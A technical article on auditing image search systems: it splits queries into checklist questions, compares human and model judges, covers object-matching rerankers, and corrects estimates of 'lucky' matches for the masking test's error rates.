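A person, or a model that takes images as input, can check a search result against each part of the query. This shows whether the picture is relevant, but a separate test is needed to show whether its score depended on the relevant content. An evaluator can combine the two to estimate what share of a system's correct results are lucky.

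### From a query to a list of questions

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), a method for checking whether generated pictures fit their prompts, splits a text into entities, attributes, relations and properties of the whole picture. It turns each into a question and records which questions depend on others. Our query gives four:

1. Is there a boy?
2. Is there a bat?
3. Is the setting a park?
4. Is the boy swinging the bat? (This depends on questions 1 and 2.)

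*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses similar questions to train image generators. If the answer to a question is "no", every question that depends on it counts as "no" without being asked. For picture D, the checker finds no bat, so the question about swinging also counts as "no". This is a sensible precaution because the models in PVFH-Bench often gave positions for objects that weren't there.

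In that training method, a picture's score is the share of questions answered "yes", so D would get 0.5. For judging search results, this score would again let a well-matched boy and park make up for a missing bat, so it is better to count a picture as relevant only if every answer is "yes". But if each of the four answers is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a suitable picture passes only 81 percent of the time.

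Splitting a text can also lose meaning. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, had models decide whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. When a model judged each part of the statement separately and a fixed rule combined the answers, it corrected 468 of the errors it had made with whole statements but made 644 new ones, out of 17,901 cases. When a model saw all the parts together, its accuracy was 75.7 percent, about the same as the 75.4 percent for whole statements. The checker should therefore see the full query alongside the questions. Otherwise it might accept a picture in which one boy holds a bat and another swings a racket.

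### What a perfect checklist leaves open

Picture B passes all four questions, whether the encoder responded to the bat or to the skis. If a model checker explains its answer by pointing to the real bat, that only shows what the checker used. The evaluator still needs a masking test to find out what the encoder used.

A foil test can't replace checking whether the search results for the same query are relevant. Beňová et al. used 100 captions and 100 pictures as queries, noted whether each model preferred the right match to handmade wrong ones, and had people judge the model's first search result. Depending on the model and whether the query was a caption or a picture, the first result was correct for 52 to 91 percent of the queries that passed the foil test and for 53 to 86 percent of those that failed. Only 14 to 35 queries failed in each comparison, so the study could have missed a moderate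 connection between passing the foil test and returning a correct first result.

### An early version from 2022

Lymperaiou, Manoliadis and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainable evaluation of language models*, proposed four measures of how a wrong first result differs from the labelled picture. In one example, the labelled picture ranked 294th for the query "A herd of zebras grazing in a lush green field".

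| Measure | What it compares | Zebra example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept agreement | Share of the labelled picture's kinds of object that the result also contains | 3 of 11 |
| Non-common concept similarity | How closely the other objects are related in WordNet, a dictionary of linked concepts (0 to 1) | 0.139 |
| Concept enumeration | Total difference in the numbers of shared objects | 6 |
| Size disagreement | Share of paired objects whose sizes differ by more than a threshold | 33.3 percent |

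The enumeration score is 6 because the result has seven zebras instead of five and five annotated manes instead of one. These numbers give much more information about the result than Recall@10, which is zero. But they miss the main fault, the dry, yellow field, because the measures cover objects and not attributes. The measures also compare the result with the labelled picture instead of the query, so the result loses points for lacking a hill and a tree trunk that the query doesn't mention.

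People who compared such results with the queries noticed the colour of the field immediately. Overall, they accepted 23.3 percent of the supposed failures as good alternatives. They found a wrong detail in 54.4 percent, but the wrong kind of object in only 5.8 percent.

In the same study, Lymperaiou and colleagues tested whether matches depended on colour by replacing the colours in 16,007 queries, about 47 percent of the total, with clearly different ones. Recall@1 fell only from 15.31 to 14.52 percent. If both figures cover all the queries, the drop among the altered ones was about 1.7 points, so most of the hits evidently did not depend on the colour. However, the system compared queries with written descriptions of the pictures, so this is evidence about language models, not image encoders.

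### How far to trust a model as judge

Studies of agreement between judges often use Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the judges agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance alone, κ is 0.6.

Beňová et al. had people and OpenAI's model o3 judge the top ten results of several search models. Three annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.64 to 0.68, and o3 agreed with each of them at 0.57 to 0.61, which makes it almost as good as another annotator. Using o3 to judge 6,554 pairs from COCO cost about $6.

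On text-to-image results, o3 wrongly rejected more pictures than it wrongly accepted, so it underestimated the share of correct results. It rejected about 20 percent of the pictures that an expert accepted, while 90 percent of those it accepted were correct. Given its overall accuracy of 83 percent, these figures imply that the expert accepted about 59 percent of the results and o3 only about 52 percent. On a smaller COCO sample, o3 missed 35 percent of the correct pairs. o3 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

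Other judges make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect pairs. When Beňová et al. used Qwen3-VL-Embedding to give yes-or-no answers, it accepted 41 to 50 percent of the incorrect pairs, although its accuracy on the benchmark's own pairs was 84.2 percent.

Agreement also depends on the task. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a model judge and people agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a retrieved picture matched a reference picture. That figure doesn't correct for chance agreement, and comparing two pictures is probably easier than checking a picture against a sentence. For searches of engineering drawings, *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) reports a κ of 0.49 to 0.69 between pairs of human raters, with partial credit for near agreement. The model judges in that study were stricter than the people.

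Models may agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), human and model judges decided which of two pictures gave stronger evidence of a value, or whether they were about the same. The three models agreed with each other at a κ of 0.55, but the best model's agreement with the human majority was only 0.30, and the other two were at 0.12 to 0.14. Judging values is more subjective than looking for a bat, but models may share mistakes on both tasks.

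A model judge might share the search system's weaknesses. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found that incidental content in pictures affected models' ratings of words more than people's. If both the search system and the judge mistake a ski for a bat, the judge will accept picture C. People should therefore check a random sample of the model's decisions, and again when the model or the gallery changes. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in tests of image generators, where a fixed judge can fail to keep up with newer generators.

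### Reranking by lists of objects

Part-by-part matching can also improve the ranking itself. Prakash and colleagues use CLIP to shortlist images, then compare the objects in the query with those in each candidate. CLIP's text encoder embeds a phrase for every object, such as "large red rubber sphere". Hungarian matching then pairs each query object with a different candidate object to minimize the total dissimilarity. A more flexible method, Fused Gromov–Wasserstein (FGW), allows partial pairings and also compares how similar the objects within each list are to each other.

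The table shows results for CLEVR-HOPE, a set of computer-generated scenes, and Visual Genome, a set of annotated photographs. The scores are shares from 0 to 1.

| Test | CLIP alone | With FGW | With Hungarian matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-HOPE, Recall@1 | 0.050 | 0.682 | 0.683 |
| CLEVR-HOPE, Recall@10 | 0.230 | 0.682 | not reported |
| Visual Genome, Recall@1 | 0.091 | 0.249 | 0.725 |

These gains are large, but the candidates' objects come from scene annotations, not the pixels. On CLEVR-HOPE, the queries come from the same annotations, so the reranker is largely matching a description with itself. This helps explain why the right picture nearly always comes first once it is on the shortlist. In an appendix, Prakash and colleagues report that a shortlist of 50 contained the right picture for 52.2 percent of queries, and that FGW then reached a Recall@10 of 52.1 percent. They do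 not explain why this is lower than the 68.2 percent in the main results. The main results could have used a longer shortlist, but it would have needed more than 100 pictures, because a shortlist of 100 contained the right one for only 66.9 percent of queries.

Neither method checks a relation such as swinging. FGW compares distances between the embeddings of object phrases, which are the same whether the boy is swinging the bat or standing beside it.

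The reranker adds little computation because it handles only the shortlist and at most about 20 objects per picture. Annotating the objects and attributes in the whole gallery takes more work. An object detector could do this, but it might mistake the skis in picture B for a bat, which would make B a lucky match again.

The results show that accurate object lists can correct many of CLIP's rankings, but not that the new scores depend on what is in the picture. If someone erased the bat from picture B but kept its annotation, the reranker's score for B would stay the same.

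### An audit in order

To estimate how often a system's correct results are lucky, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real queries and sort them by type, such as objects, attributes and actions, before running any search.
2. Take the top result for each query and have judges check every query unit. They should not see the score or know which system returned the picture.
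3. Draw a random sample of the relevant results and run a masking test with a control edit on each. Decide beforehand how large the difference between the two drops in score must be for a match to count as grounded.
4. Record a result as undecided if different fillings give different answers, if the edit leaves traces of the object, or if two cues could each have produced the score.
5. Report the results for each type of query, including the number of undecided cases.

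Suppose an evaluator runs 400 queries and the top result is relevant for 300 of them, a precision of 75 percent. The evaluator tests 150 of these 300 results and flags 30, or 20 percent, as lucky. When this 20 percent is used as an estimate for further queries of the same kind, its 95 percent margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

The test itself makes mistakes. Let *a* be the share of lucky matches it catches and *c* the share of grounded matches it clears. If θ is the true share of lucky matches, the share it flags, *f*, should be

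$$f = a\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the lucky matches it catches, and the second is the grounded ones it flags by mistake. Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for model judges, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{f + c - 1}{a + c - 1}$$

If the test flags 85 percent of lucky matches and clears 95 percent of grounded ones, the corrected share of lucky matches is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 18.75 percent. About 6 of the 30 flags are probably false alarms, and the test probably missed about 4 lucky matches.

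Grounded precision is the share of all top results that are relevant and grounded, meaning that their score depends on the right content. Here it is 0.75 × (1 − 0.1875), or about 61 percent, while 75 percent of top results are relevant.

The average can hide large differences between types of query. Suppose half of the 400 queries name only objects and the other half describe an action:

| Queries | Relevant | Tested | Flagged | Corrected lucky share | Grounded precision |
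|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 about objects | 180 | 90 | 9 | 6.25% | 84.4% |
| 200 about actions | 120 | 60 | 21 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All 400 | 300 | 150 | 30 | 18.75% | 60.9% |

The correction lowers the estimated share of lucky matches from 10 to 6.25 percent for objects but raises it from 35 to 37.5 percent for actions. With these error rates, false alarms outnumber missed cases when fewer than 25 percent of matches are lucky, and the reverse is true above 25 percent.

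When some cases are undecided, the estimate should be a range. If 10 of the 120 unflagged results were undecided, the flagged share would be between 20 percent (if none of the 10 should have been flagged) and 26.7 percent (if all of them should have been). Grounded precision would be between about 55 and 61 percent. Leaving the 10 cases out would assume that they are lucky as often as the others, which is doubtful if small objects are both harder to edit and more likely to produce lucky matches.

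### When the test's error rates are uncertain

The 85 and 95 percent also have to come from somewhere. An evaluator can estimate them by running the test on a calibration set, a collection of matches already known to be lucky or grounded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected share:

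$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{a+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of results tested, and the calibration set contains $m_0$ grounded and $m_1$ lucky matches. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly, which helps with small samples.) For our example, without that adjustment and treating the precision of 75 percent as exact, the intervals are:

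| Calibration set | Lucky share, percent | Grounded precision, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 10.7 to 26.8 | 55 to 67 |
| 100 lucky and 100 grounded matches | 9.5 to 28.0 | 54 to 68 |
| 20 lucky and 20 grounded matches | 5.7 to 31.8 | 51 to 71 |

Errors on grounded matches affect the estimate most because most of the relevant results are grounded. If the test cleared only 90 percent of grounded matches instead of 95, the corrected lucky share would be 13.3 percent. If it cleared only 80 percent, the share would be zero, since false alarms alone could explain all 30 flags.

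A weak test can make the correction useless. The denominator, *a* + *c* − 1, approaches zero as the test's accuracy approaches chance, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. With *a* and *c* both at 60 percent, our example would give an impossible lucky share of −100 percent. To fix this, the evaluator would have to improve the test rather than the formula.

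*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study estimates the margin of error by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing whole papers at random and simulating new values for the two error rates. Redrawing whole papers matters because comments on the same paper are related. For the same reason, an image search audit that tests several results per query should redraw whole queries.

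The method assumes that the test's error rates for lucky and grounded matches are the same in the calibration set and in the audit. The share of lucky matches may differ between the two, as Lee and colleagues show. A masking test may well be less reliable for a thin bat than for a bus, so each type of query may need its own calibration set.

Finding matches with known answers is also harder for this test than for a test of relevance, because people can't see what produced a score. The evaluator could create such matches by training a model to rely on an artificial cue, as Bleeker and colleagues did with digits, and then check how often the test detects the cue. But digits are easy to find and remove, so a test that catches 85 percent of matches based on digits may catch a much smaller share of those based on a baseball field. The correction would then underestimate the share of lucky matches.
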